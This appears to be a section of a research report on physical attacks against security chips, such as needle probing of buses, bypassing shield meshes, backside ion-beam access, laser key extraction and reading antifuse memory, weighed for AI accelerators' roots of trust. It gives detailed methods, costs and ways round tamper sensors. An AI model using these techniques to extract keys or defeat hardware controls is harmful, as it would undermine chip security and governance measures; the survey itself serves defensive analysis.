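A bus is a set of parallel wires that carries data between parts of a chip, such as the memory and the processor. Reading a security chip's memory cell by cell is usually impractical, according to Kömmerling and Kuhn, whereas everything the processor uses has to cross the bus. Many designers encrypt the memory. But a processor can't run an encrypted instruction, and a signing circuit can't use an encrypted key, so the chip has to decrypt them first. Some wires between the memory and the circuit that uses the data must therefore carry it unencrypted.

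This means the attacker can follow the wires from the memory to where they come out of the decryption circuit and put the needle there, without breaking the cipher or even understanding it. According to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, recording one bus line during the calculation is enough to reconstruct the key for common algorithms such as AES and RSA, unless the chip disguises the calculation.

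In an accelerator, the obvious target is the private key that the chip uses to identify itself. Some designers avoid storing this key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the key from random manufacturing differences each time the chip starts. This defeats an attacker who reads the memory of a switched-off chip. But the key still has to travel from the PUF to the circuit that uses it, and Anderson expects attackers to probe it on the way.

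### Needles, pads and repeated runs

Kömmerling and Kuhn describe a probe as a springy tungsten hair with a tip less than 0.1 micrometres wide. It can record the voltage on a wire or force the wire to a different voltage. A tip of that size would cover about three of the finest wires in a 5 nm-class chip, so the attacker has to bring the signal out to a larger contact. A focused ion beam can make one by drilling a narrow hole down to the wire, filling it with metal, and laying a pad several micrometres wide on the surface.

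The pad gives the needle a large enough target, but it also slows the signal. A wire changes voltage only as fast as the transistor driving it can supply charge, and the pad, needle and amplifier add capacitance, so they need charge too. A short wire inside a modern chip might have a capacitance of 20 femtofarads, and even a good probe can add that much again, so the signal may arrive too late for the chip to work properly. IOActive (2012), a security company, lists the load from the needles among the obstacles that took Tarnovsky four months to overcome in his Infineon attack. Slowing the chip's clock gives the signal more time, but smartcards often have an alarm that detects a slow clock.

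Needles are also bulky compared with the wires, so only a few fit over the same spot. *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, a 2013 talk by the Infineon engineers Janke and Laackmann, gave five as the typical number. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) put the limit at eight on the most advanced commercial station, and no station with more needles seems to have come on the market since.

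Eight needles can still read a much wider bus if the chip does the same thing every time it starts. The attacker records a few lines, moves the needles, restarts the chip and records a few more. Kömmerling and Kuhn used two to four probes for buses with more than 20 lines, and overlapped the recordings so that they could align them. With eight needles, one kept on the same line as a reference, a 128-line bus would take 19 runs. The runs are quick, but making 128 pads could take weeks, and each pad risks ruining the chip.

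An attacker would therefore look for a shortcut. Dexter and Nohl say in *Low Cost Chip Microprobing* that two needles are enough to read out a whole memory if one of them interferes with the processor's instructions, much as the pay-television pirates did.

Repeating a run doesn't help the attacker if the chip makes every run different. One way is masking, in which the chip splits each secret bit into several random bits, called shares. The secret is 1 if an odd number of the shares are 1, and 0 otherwise. If there are nine shares, an attacker with eight needles sees at most eight and learns nothing about the secret. The attacker can't get the missing share from the next run, because the chip splits the secret afresh each time.

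Bank cards have used masking for well over a decade. It is a good defence against needles, although the circuits grow quickly with the number of shares. But the mathematical proof assumes a limit on how many wires the attacker can watch at once. Knechtel (2021) warns in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* that such guarantees no longer hold when attackers exceed the assumed limit, and an attacker who shines a laser through the back of the chip can read many more than eight points.

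### Skorobogatov's attack on encrypted memory

*How microprobing can attack encrypted memory* (Skorobogatov, 2017) reports the best public test of encryption inside a chip. The target was an undocumented 8-bit security microcontroller from the car industry, made in a 0.35-micrometre process. Its program memory and the buses leading to it were encrypted. If the chip replaced each of the 256 possible byte values with another according to a secret table, there would be more than 10^506 possible tables, far too many to try.

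Skorobogatov put eight needles on the eight data lines and used them to feed values to the processor. He went through all 256 values at one address and watched how the processor reacted, which gave him the whole table for that address. The encryption turned out to be very weak, because the chip only combined each byte with a fixed number that depended on the address.

After doing this for a few addresses, he could feed in a tiny, correctly encrypted program that made the processor output the contents of any memory location. Reading the whole 64-kilobyte memory space took less than an hour. Kuhn had used the same idea against the Dallas chip in the 1990s, but on wires outside the chip. At Skorobogatov's second-hand prices, the probing station, eight needles and a laser cutter to expose the wires would cost about $5,600.

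This was an old chip, and Skorobogatov says parts of the attack would be harder on a newer one. Wires made in a process of 0.25 micrometres or smaller need an ion beam. On a 32-bit bus, the table for one address has about 4.3 billion entries, which would take five days at 10,000 tries a second, compared with nearly 60 million years on a 64-bit bus.

So a wide bus with good encryption rules out this particular attack. Width doesn't help much if the encryption is as weak as it was here, because one known value would reveal the fixed number for that address. It also doesn't stop an attacker who puts the needles after the decryption circuit and just listens. Skorobogatov also suggests random delays at start-up and a limit on how often someone can restart the chip, both of which would hinder repeated runs too.

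### How a shield mesh works

A mesh consists of long, thin wires that wind back and forth above the circuits, usually in the top metal layer. In a passive mesh, the chip only checks that the wires are intact. STM's original mesh had a sensor line that zigzagged around grounded lines, and the chip overwrote its keys if it found a break or a short circuit when it powered up. Because the expected signal never changes, an attacker can hold the line at the right voltage with a needle and then cut it, although Anderson says this can be fragile.

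An active mesh sends a changing test signal into one end of each line and checks what comes out at the other. If the signal is random or encrypted, the attacker can't predict it and so can't fake it. But the attacker can still add a metal bridge between two points on the same line and cut away the loop between them. The real signal then takes the shorter route and arrives unchanged. The research poster *iPROBE* lists this as a weakness of active meshes. Another is that an attacker can edit the control circuit to turn the whole mesh off.

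Products have also had simpler flaws. Kömmerling and Kuhn found a chip whose bus stuck out several micrometres beyond the edge of its mesh, leaving that part exposed to probes. In other products, a break in the mesh only set a warning flag, and the software was supposed to notice the flag and erase the memory. This didn't work if the attacker had already stopped the software from running normally. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended building sensors into the start-up sequence, so that a chip with a disabled sensor wouldn't run.

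A chip without a battery also can't respond to tampering while it is off. An attacker can cut and repair the mesh with the power disconnected, and the chip will detect only faults that remain when it starts. An accelerator would have the same problem unless its board or enclosure kept the mesh powered continuously.

Some detectors sense the probe needle itself rather than the hole cut to reach the wire. A needle's capacitance slows signals on the wire it touches, so a small circuit can send a pulse down several bus lines and raise an alarm if one pulse arrives late. This needs much less metal than a mesh. But the circuit has to tolerate ordinary variation between wires, so it may miss a probe with very low capacitance, and it can't detect a laser, which adds no capacitance.

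### How fine the mesh has to be

An attacker who can drill between the mesh lines doesn't need to fake or reroute anything. Ion beams can drill only so deep for a given width, and engineers call the ratio of depth to width the aspect ratio. The narrowest hole a beam can make at the mesh is therefore roughly the depth from the mesh to the target divided by the beam's maximum aspect ratio. The mesh blocks this attack if its gaps are narrower than that.

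Suppose the target wire is 3 micrometres below the mesh. If the attacker's beam can drill a hole 5 times as deep as it is wide, the hole will be 600 nm wide at the mesh. At the ratio of 12 that Kömmerling and Kuhn reported in 1999, it will be 250 nm wide. A mesh with 400 nm gaps would be cut by the wider hole, but the narrower one could pass between its wires. To detect both, the designer needs gaps under 250 nm. The thick upper layers of an accelerator are too coarse for that, so the mesh would have to go in one of the finer layers, where space for wiring is scarce. The attacker actually needs a little more room than the hole's width, since the hole also has to miss all the ordinary wires above the target.

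Gao, Wang and colleagues say existing shields offer only limited resistance because they don't account for what the ion beam can do. They use design software to plan the layout with the beam in mind. Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini (2023), in *SALSy*, tried a related approach that includes hiding sensitive wires under less sensitive ones. They had a 65 nm chip made to test their method, and it used only modestly more power, but they considered only probing from the front.

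Janke and Laackmann said in 2013 that ion beams could bypass conventional shields and work on 22 nm chips with ten metal layers. Their employer sells shielded chips, so it had little reason to exaggerate what the beams could do.

### Going in through the back

A conventional mesh covers only the front of the chip. In *Security of the IC Backside* (2013), Nedospasov argued that all the metal on the front was making the back much more attractive to attackers, and that chip makers could do little about it.

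He and Tarnovsky were part of a team that had just shown how to do it. Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013) presented the work, *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, at a computer security conference. Their target was a low-security Atmel chip often found in TiVo video recorders, according to iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips*.

Nedospasov gave more detail that December at the annual congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association. The team polished the silicon down to 25 or 30 micrometres and used an infrared camera to navigate. They then dug a trench with an ion beam, continued down to a wire in the third metal layer, and laid metal so that a needle could reach the signal. They accidentally joined two wires at first, but separated them with the beam. They also changed the settings stored in a microcontroller's fuses by connecting or disconnecting the fuses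 from the back of the chip.

The equipment was modest. The ion beam machine was ten years old, and at one point the motors that moved the sample failed, so somebody had to turn the screws by hand. The chips were also five to ten years old. iTnews described a low-security chip, but also reported that the method could work on highly secure ones, which is plausible. Nedospasov expected a 90 nm smartcard to be no problem but thought things would get "more hairy" at 45 nm.

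The back of an accelerator chip is the natural way in because it already faces up, and a conventional mesh would be underneath. The chip's features are so small that probing them is difficult. An attacker who thinned a small area to 300 nm could in principle drill a hole 25 nm wide, about the size of a modern transistor's contacts, at an aspect ratio of 12. Nobody seems to have published a needle recording from either side of a running 5 nm-class chip.

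Even when chips are easier to probe, an attacker can lose many of them. *Backside contacting of individual signals in multilayer ICs for chip forensics*, a 2024 thesis from Delft, found that every step was possible without losing the chip's data, but too few chips survived each step to complete a working contact. Such losses would discourage a state less than a student project. Nedospasov told the CCC audience that Tarnovsky had destroyed about 80 Infineon chips before his first success.

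Nedospasov added that once an attacker knows the layout, each further chip should take about one attempt. This weakens the fleet view but doesn't refute it, because if every accelerator has its own key, the laboratory still has to thin, drill and probe each one.

### Protecting the back

Several groups have since designed shields for the back of the chip. *Chip security shield blocks backside hacks* (Clarke) describes one that Leti, a French research institute, announced in 2017. It has a winding metal track between two layers of polymer, one of which is opaque to infrared and hides the track from the attacker's camera. *A Structure for Protection of Security-Sensitive ICs against Attacks through Silicon Backside* (Amini, 2021) presents another, developed at the Technical University of Berlin. Other proposals bury a copper track in the silicon, or have the chip measure the electrical properties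 of its own package to tell whether someone has opened it.

It is unclear whether any of these has reached a product. Leti said that smartcards and connected devices would benefit from its shield, and no AI accelerator is publicly known to have a back-side shield.

Heat is probably the main reason to doubt that an accelerator could use a polymer shield over its whole back. A typical polymer conducts heat several hundred times worse than silicon. If 600 watts had to pass through a 10-micrometre polymer layer covering 800 mm², the die would run nearly 40°C hotter. A metal track buried in the silicon would impede heat much less.

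### Covering the whole die or just the root of trust

Smartcard makers can afford to cover the whole die with a shield mesh because their dies are at most about 25 mm². Nobody seems to have published what it would cost to cover an 800 mm² accelerator, but wire length gives a rough comparison. With one mesh line every 200 nm, covering the whole accelerator die would take 4 km of wire, while covering only a 1 mm² root of trust would take 5 metres.

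The length matters because a manufacturing defect anywhere in the mesh looks like an attack. The manufacturer would have to throw away an expensive die or accept some broken lines, which an attacker could exploit. A full mesh would also take a layer of fine wiring away from the arithmetic circuits, or require an extra layer. Covering only the root of trust would avoid nearly all of these problems. Since the root of trust produces little heat, even a polymer shield on its back might be tolerable.

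Leaving out the mesh could help hide the root of trust, but it probably wouldn't delay a state laboratory much. Anderson points out that security circuits on a large chip can hide among billions of other transistors, whereas those on a small chip may need a shield. A mesh over the root of trust alone would show an attacker where to dig. Even without a mesh, a state laboratory can find the root of trust by photographing the design or by watching which part of the chip becomes active when it signs something.

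A small mesh also protects keys better than it protects the off-switch. The private key never has to leave the root of trust, so the designers can keep every wire that carries it under the mesh. But the signal that stops the arithmetic circuits has to travel outside the root of trust, and an attacker could attack it anywhere along that route.

Petrie's design spreads thousands of locks across the die, which would avoid having one such wire, but each lock might need its own mesh. Two thousand locks of 0.01 mm² each would total 20 mm², or 2.5% of the die, which seems acceptable on the front. On the back, the shields would sit among the circuits that produce most of the heat.

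## Can light through the back of the chip read its secrets?

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an attacker with a suitable microscope can watch a flip-chip's transistors through the back of the chip without touching them. Needles are more limited, because each one has to touch a wire and only about eight fit over the same spot.

An electron in silicon can absorb a photon only if the photon has enough energy to free the electron from its bond, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts. Photons of visible light have more than that, so silicon stops most of them within a few micrometres. Photons have less energy at longer wavelengths, and beyond about 1,100 nm they have too little to be absorbed this way. Photons from a 1,300 nm laser have 0.95 electronvolts, so they pass through the full thickness of a die.

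Failure analysts look through the back of a chip because a dozen or more layers of metal block the view from the front. Researchers have used the same techniques to extract secrets from chips made in 60, 28 and 20 nm processes. It is much less clear that these techniques would work on an accelerator, whose transistors are far smaller than the wavelength of the light.

### How light reveals a transistor's state

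A transistor gives off a little light when it switches. The electric field inside it accelerates electrons, and a few of them release energy as photons, which a sensitive camera can collect. *Optical surveillance on silicon chips* (University of Cambridge, 2009), the slides of a talk by Skorobogatov, gives a yield of one photon per 100 to 10,000 switches. The camera detects fewer than 1% of these photons, so a transistor must switch at least 10,000 times, and perhaps over a million, for each photon the camera records.

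A bit that holds a constant value gives off very little light, so photon emission is better for finding a circuit than for reading what it stores. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes using emission to narrow down where to aim a laser on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Laser pulses then re-enabled a debugging feature that was supposed to stay locked. Light can interfere with a circuit as well as reveal its state, although on an ordinary chip the interference is momentary.

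Laser voltage probing shows how the voltage at one point changes over time. The attacker aims an infrared beam at a transistor and measures the reflection. How much light the silicon absorbs depends on its number of free charges, which changes when the transistor switches. The effect is so small that analysts have to average over millions of repetitions to see it clearly, according to *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods* (Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues, 2022).

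In frequency mapping, the beam sweeps across the chip while a filter keeps only reflections that flicker at a chosen frequency. If a register switches from 0 to 1 and back 5 million times a second, the attacker sets the filter to 5 MHz and the register shows up as a bright spot. Like voltage probing, this works only on signals that repeat, so it would miss a key that masking splits differently in every run.

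Thermal laser stimulation can read a value that never changes. A memory cell is essentially a pair of inverters that hold each other's state. In each inverter, one transistor is on and the other is off. When the laser warms one end of a transistor that is on, the temperature difference creates a small voltage. That voltage reaches a transistor that is off and turns it on very slightly, so a little more current leaks through the cell. The attacker records the supply current as the laser scans and maps it to the laser's position. The current rises at different corners of the cell depending on whether it holds a 1 or a 0.

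Laser logic state imaging also reads stored values. The attacker adds a small ripple to the chip's supply voltage, which makes the laser light reflected by switched-on transistors flicker at the ripple's frequency. Transistors that are off hardly flicker, so a single image can show the contents of all the registers in view. Those contents must not change during the scan, so the attacker usually has to stop the chip's clock, the regular signal that makes registers take on new values.

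### The published attacks

Many of the published attacks are on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer sets after manufacture by loading a design file. The file is valuable, so the customer can store it encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, used a laser to read the design data from a 28 nm FPGA after the chip had decrypted it, so they didn't need the key. The optical work and the reverse engineering took less than 10 working days, and they didn't have to thin or polish the chip.

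Newer FPGAs could count their restarts and wipe the key after too many, which would stop an attack that depends on repetition. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues avoided this defence on a 20 nm Xilinx chip by reading the key from a small battery-powered memory while the chip was switched off. They located the memory by comparing infrared images with the floorplan in Xilinx's design software, then scanned it with a laser while measuring the battery current.

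The attack took about 7 hours to develop, and extracting another key took less than 15 minutes. The software correctly read all seven test keys. At a rental price of $300 an hour, including an operator, development would cost $2,100 and each key $75. If keys were as easy to extract from accelerators, a state with one such microscope could read 10,000 of them in about 15 weeks, which would count strongly against the fleet view.

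The Xilinx memory was an unusually easy target, though. Its cells were about 3 micrometres across, ten times as wide as ordinary memory cells on a 20 nm chip, probably because the designers wanted them to be reliable and use little power. The memory also had its own battery supply, so no other circuit added noise to the measurement.

Masking protects a chip much less against a laser than against needles. If the chip splits each secret bit into nine shares, an attacker with eight needles can't recover the bit. Krachenfels and colleagues ran masked encryption on a 60 nm FPGA, stopped the clock partway through, and took a logic state image. The image showed every share at once, far more than the proof behind masking allows for, so they could recombine the shares. They needed only one run, so changing the random values on the next run would not have stopped them.

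Extra shares also add little time to the attack. Reading a key took an estimated 65 minutes with three shares and 108 minutes with five. At that rate, nine shares would take a little over three hours.

These times assume that the attacker knows which registers hold the key. When Krachenfels and colleagues didn't know, they imaged all the registers at 12 consecutive clock steps, which took 24 hours for a version with two shares. They gave the values to a program that searches for solutions to large sets of logical constraints. The program identified which register was which and recovered the key in under two hours. In simulations, the same method worked with up to seven shares.

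*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) removed more of the manual work. The team loaded random known keys into a training chip, took images of it, and trained neural networks to predict each key bit from an image. The networks could recover unknown keys from other chips of the same type with high accuracy. This worked on 20, 60 and 180 nm chips without knowledge of their layout. The attack may be harder on an accelerator, because its owner probably can't choose the private key and so has no labelled images to train on.

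Finding the right part of a big chip can take longer than reading that part. Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation to the Rescue*, calculate that testing every square micrometre of a 96 mm² Intel H610 chipset with a laser would take 111 days at a tenth of a second each. They added a ripple to one of the chipset's 12 separate power supplies at a time and looked for the parts that responded. This cut the area to search by about 90 to 98%, which would reduce the 111 days to between 2 and 11. Intel puts its root of trust in this chipset, so the method is directly relevant to governed chips.

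The weakness of logic state imaging was that the attacker had to stop the clock, which a secure chip generates internally and can monitor. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this on 28 nm FPGAs by lowering the supply voltage, which stops a chip's logic before its memory loses its contents. The FPGAs normally ran at 1 volt and stopped at around 0.6 volts, with their registers intact.

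The chip's voltage alarm detected a voltage drop that took 400 microseconds but missed one that took 80. Two published clock monitors detected that the clock had stopped, but they couldn't overwrite the secrets because the circuits for doing so had also frozen.

Mitard and colleagues could then tell whether a frozen register held a 1 or a 0 from an image that took about 35 minutes to capture. At that rate per bit, reading a 256-bit key would take about six days, or less if several registers fitted into one image. They also recovered one byte of a masked key from a frozen chip, but they did so by measuring how its power supply reflected radio-frequency signals, not with light.

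Most of these attacks come from one group of researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and their former colleagues, which is a reason for some caution about how easily another laboratory could repeat them. But the techniques are standard in failure analysis, and a state could hire people who use them every day.

### The resolution limit at 5 nm

The smallest detail a microscope can distinguish is roughly the wavelength of the light divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture. The numerical aperture is a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects, multiplied by the refractive index of the material the light passes through. In air, it can't exceed 1. Lohrke and colleagues used a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.71, so at 1,300 nm their limit was 1,300 / (2 × 0.71), or about 915 nm.

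Analysts can resolve finer detail with a solid immersion lens, a small dome that they press against the back of the chip so that the light doesn't cross an air gap. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, which allows a numerical aperture of 3.3. At a wavelength of 1,300 nm, the resolution limit is then 1,300 / (2 × 3.3), or about 200 nm.

An ordinary memory cell in a 5 nm-class process has roughly the area of a square 145 nm on a side, so the laser spot is wider than the cell. To tell a 1 from a 0, the attacker has to see which transistors inside the cell are on, and that requires detail finer than the cell. Lohrke and colleagues expected thermal stimulation with the best immersion lens then available to work on cells down to about 470 nm across, more than three times the width of a 5 nm-class cell. They also warned that FinFETs might respond differently to heating. Infrared light therefore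 almost certainly can't read an accelerator's ordinary memory cell by cell.

An attacker doesn't need to see single transistors if a larger group of them looks different when it holds a 1. People have been too quick to rely on small transistors for protection before. An article that ASM International published in 2016 estimated that the smallest unit an optical attack has to separate is about eight times the minimum feature size, so a conventional microscope with a resolution of about 1 micrometre would be useful only on chips of 120 nm or larger. A year later, Tajik and colleagues used that resolution on a 28 nm chip.

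Registers are the obvious larger target, because a key has to pass through them when the chip uses it. A register bit typically has 20 to 30 transistors. On the 7 nm chip that Ravikumar and colleagues studied, a logic cell with more than 40 transistors measured 670 by 480 nm. A register bit on a 5 nm-class chip might therefore cover 0.1 to 0.2 square micrometres, which is five to ten times the area of a memory cell and three to six times that of the laser spot. Reading registers therefore looks borderline, especially when other registers are packed closely around them.

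Ravikumar and colleagues provide the best evidence that software can help. Their laser spot was about 190 nm wide and covered many of the chip's FinFETs at once. The researchers simulated the mixture of signals that each beam position should produce and compared it with the measurements. This located the beam to within about 10 nm, which let them subtract the signals from neighbouring transistors. The recovered signal had a 97% correlation with the expected one for the largest group of connected transistors they tested, and 59% for the smallest, which had two gates, each about 10 nm wide.

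However, some of the authors work for AMD, and the team had the chip's layout and knew which test patterns it was running. An attacker would have to recover the layout first and would not know the neighbouring signals. The method also needs many repetitions, so masking would still be a serious obstacle.

An attacker may find it easier to read secrets through a chip's test circuits. Manufacturers link registers into long scan chains so that they can shift the contents out and check them. If an attacker can make a chain shift, the contents of many registers pass the same point one after another, so the attacker has to resolve only that point. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues, 2024) presents this kind of optical probing as a way to extract sensitive data. A designer can disable the chains after testing, but then failure analysts lose a tool they rely on.

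### Shorter wavelengths and electron beams

Halving the wavelength halves the size of the smallest visible detail, but silicon absorbs light at the shorter wavelength. In *Contactless Visible Light Probing for Nanoscale ICs through 10 μm Bulk Silicon* (2015), Boit, Lohrke and colleagues tried red light on thinned chips. They got no image through 30 micrometres of silicon, a very faint one through 20, and a good one through 10. Silicon also absorbs too much red light to serve as the immersion lens, so they proposed making the lens from gallium phosphide.

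An abstract in *ISTFA 2016* reports a resolution of 110 nm on a 10 nm-class chip, using a yellow 577 nm laser and a gallium phosphide lens. That is finer than the width of a 5 nm-class memory cell, but probably too coarse to see which of the cell's transistors are on. It should help substantially with reading registers.

Thermo Fisher Scientific sells a tool of this kind that uses both visible and infrared light, for chips of 10 nm and below. Preparing the sample is the hard part. A 2023 roadmap from ASM International says that visible light requires less than 5 micrometres of silicon and calls such thinning "highly challenging and risky". According to *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026), engineers were still debating in November 2025 whether to use 785 or 1,064 nm light. The choice often depended on thinning requirements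 and heat, and one possible solution was to thin only a small area.

Visible light also frees charges in the silicon that absorbs it. These charges disturb the attacker's measurement and could set off a light sensor on the chip. Thinning the chip leaves a mark that an inspector could find, whereas an infrared scan through an untouched back might leave none. The attacks that would work best on an accelerator are therefore easier to detect than the ones that worked on FPGAs.

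Electron beams avoid the wavelength problem almost entirely. The number of electrons that come back from a surface depends on its voltage, so an electron microscope can distinguish a wire carrying a 1 from a wire carrying a 0. The beam hardly penetrates silicon, though. Zhang, in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary*, says such methods are driving a need for ever thinner silicon or even its complete removal. The chip also has to run in a vacuum, where it is hard to cool and connect to test equipment. A state laboratory could probably do this for one chip, especially as the root of trust needs little power, but it would be a slow way to read keys from thousands.

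### Power wiring on the back

Transistors in 2 nm-class chips have a metal gate all the way round the channel, which makes optical attacks harder by blocking light from reaching the channel. According to ASM International, laser attacks may still work because the beam can reach the ends of the transistor, but photon-emission analysis is affected more because the emitted light shifts to longer wavelengths.

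The bigger obstacle is the power wiring on the back of some of these chips. Manufacturers are moving it there to relieve congestion on the front and deliver a steadier voltage. *Innovative Thermal Approaches to Fault Isolation in Three-Dimensional Semiconductor Structures* (Chinone and Tominaga, 2025) states that metal on the back "blocks direct optical access" to the transistors. Chinone and Tominaga work for Hamamatsu, which makes the microscopes used in several of the attacks above and so has no incentive to exaggerate the problem.

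This wiring doesn't completely block an attacker's view. Heat spreads through metal, and *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE*, a paper from November 2025, describes using a thermal camera to find faults in 2 nm logic with back-side power. The spreading also blurs the image, so it might help locate the root of trust but would be very unlikely to show individual key bits. *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* reports that emission cameras sensitive to wavelengths of about 2,500 nm give better images of these chips. At that wavelength, the resolution is only about 380 nm, even with an immersion lens.

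An attacker could also cut through the metal. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells both ion beams and electron-beam probers, says laser access from the back is effectively impossible unless an ion beam first clears a path. Cutting would turn a semi-invasive attack into an invasive one. The wires also power the circuit the attacker wants to observe, so cutting them might shut it down. If the attacker cut only a small window over the root of trust, the circuit might keep running, provided the surrounding wires could supply enough current.

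Chip makers also have to find faults in these chips, so they are funding work to get around the problem. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025), from Intel, reports a new procedure that combines better probes, sample preparation and electrical diagnosis. In *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), engineers from TSMC and Thermo Fisher present electron-beam probing of a device made in TSMC's A16 process. Back-side power is therefore likely to raise the cost of attacking each chip for years, which helps protect a fleet, but it is unlikely to keep a well-equipped state out of a single chip. It does not protect the H100 or the B200, whose power wiring is on the front.

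### Sensors and other defences

Many of the usual defences have gaps, most of which Lohrke and colleagues or Mitard and colleagues discuss.

| Defence | What it should do | How an attacker can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Light sensor | Detect the laser | Use infrared light, which a silicon sensor doesn't absorb |
| Opaque coating | Block the view | Polish it off |
| Temperature sensor | Detect heating by the laser | Read a battery-backed key while the sensor has no power |
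| Limit on restarts | Prevent repeated measurements | Use a technique that needs only one scan |
| Clock monitor | Wipe secrets if the clock stops | Freeze the wiping circuit as well |
| Voltage monitor | Raise an alarm if the voltage drops | Lower the voltage faster than the monitor can react |

A coating that the chip can monitor is harder to remove unnoticed, but it needs power and, on an accelerator, must not trap too much heat. For battery-backed keys, Lohrke and colleagues built a circuit that adds random noise to the battery current. With enough noise, they could no longer make out the memory, even at full laser power. They estimated that a small battery could run the noisy circuit and the memory for about 11 years, not counting the power needed to generate the noise.

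Accelerators could avoid most of the problem by keeping the private key in registers as briefly as possible. A signature takes a fraction of a second, whereas a logic state image takes minutes or hours, so the attacker has to freeze the chip at the right moment. Krachenfels and colleagues note that some encryption circuits don't clear their registers when they finish, so the attacker doesn't need to freeze the chip. Clearing them would be an easy improvement.

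Preventing the freeze is harder. Mitard and colleagues want sensors that can destroy a secret without a clock signal, but nobody had manufactured the designs they cite. They also suggest burying the supply wiring inside the circuit board or enclosing the board. These measures would slow a state that owns the board but probably not stop it.

A voltage regulator inside the chip might be more practical. It would hold the root of trust's supply voltage steady, keeping out the ripple that logic state imaging requires. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest this too, but warn that the ripple may pass through the regulator if an attacker lowers the regulator's own supply voltage far enough.

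## Can stored keys be read, and what does one key unlock?

Probes and lasers read a key while the chip is using it, so the laboratory has to keep the chip running. It may be easier to read the memory that stores the key between uses. A chip that is switched off can't raise an alarm, needs no cooling and often doesn't have to survive. The laboratory can take it apart by any method that leaves the stored key intact, and the key may be only 256 bits long.

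### Mask ROM and metal fuses

Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical layout. For instance, a connection between two wires might stand for a 1 and a missing connection for a 0. To read it, a laboratory removes the layers above the pattern and photographs it, and software converts the pictures into data. Video-game enthusiasts do this to preserve old games (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*). An accelerator's finer features would require an electron microscope and more careful delayering, but a state laboratory could practise on dead chips.

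The factory prints the same pattern on every chip, so every chip shares any secret stored in mask ROM. According to *On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process*, manufacturers moved device keys into other kinds of memory because ROM was easy to photograph. Mask ROM still suits data that must be permanent but need not be secret. Petrie would store the public key for checking licences in mask ROM, partly so that nobody could misconfigure it after manufacturing.

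A metal fuse is a thin wire that a strong current melts. The manufacturer can burn a different pattern of fuses into each chip, so each chip can hold its own key. But melting leaves a gap, which on one 1970s chip was about 700 nm wide and visible in an ordinary microscope. Some later fuses use a strip of silicon with a metal compound on top. The current pushes the compound towards one end, leaving a bare stretch that is visible in an electron microscope. Smaller fuses don't seem to stop a good laboratory, since the European police project EXFILES read the fuses of recent phone chips.

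### Antifuses and the RP2350

An antifuse starts out as an insulator, and a high voltage punches a conducting path through it. In modern designs the insulator can be about a nanometre thick, so the path is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope. It can be seen with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip. One commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg's team slightly over $3,000 per slice. At roughly one slice per bit, imaging a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

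That would deter a pirate more than a state, but the industry came to regard antifuses as very secure. One supplier called their contents "virtually impossible" to detect. According to Zonenberg and colleagues, a well-known security-testing firm generally assumed that attackers could read flash and fuses but not antifuses.

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, publicly tested this assumption. Its RP2350 microcontroller costs about a dollar, and TSMC makes it in a 40 nm process. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get a secret out of the chip's antifuse memory. Nobody managed it in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

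Zonenberg and four colleagues at IOActive found that they could tell blown antifuses from intact ones without seeing the damage itself. They took the chip out of its package and ground it down to the contacts, the tiny metal plugs that connect the memory cells to the wiring. Then they scanned the contacts with a weak ion beam, which deposits positive charge. A blown antifuse conducts, so the charge drains away and the contact above it looks bright. If the antifuse is intact, the charge builds up and pulls back electrons that the detector would otherwise collect, so the contact looks dark.

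Failure analysts call this technique passive voltage contrast. It didn't work with an electron beam because the beam's negative charge switched off the transistor in each cell, which blocked the path.

The main limitation is that two cells share each contact, and the contact looks bright if either cell's antifuse is blown. If the cells next to the key are blank, as Zonenberg and colleagues expect they often will be, the image shows the key exactly. If they hold another random key, about a quarter of the contacts will be dark, which identifies about 32 bits of a 128-bit key as zeros and leaves about 96 uncertain, too many to guess.

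The team needed two test chips and about three days to work out which contact belonged to which address. They then read one of the memory's 24 blocks, containing 2,048 pairs of bits, in about an hour, not counting the grinding. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, a white paper for IOActive, estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks of preparation, then one to two days per chip to extract a key. One target chip could be enough, though they expect an attacker to get several in case of damage. Preparation can also destroy the data, as it did when the team tried a different way of removing material and blew every antifuse in the memory.

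A shield mesh would hardly have helped, because the attacker grinds it away while the chip is off. The grinding also destroys the chip, which greatly affects what the attacker can do with the key.

The team read factory settings and its own test patterns, so Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says they "almost" demonstrated extraction. The company still paid them the full $20,000, as it did three other winners. Raspberry Pi advised customers to store the opposite value in the second cell of each pair, so that every contact looks bright. An attacker might get round this by using the ion beam to disable one cell of each pair. The company also suggested storing a larger block of paired bits and computing the key from the whole block, so that the attacker has many more bits to separate.

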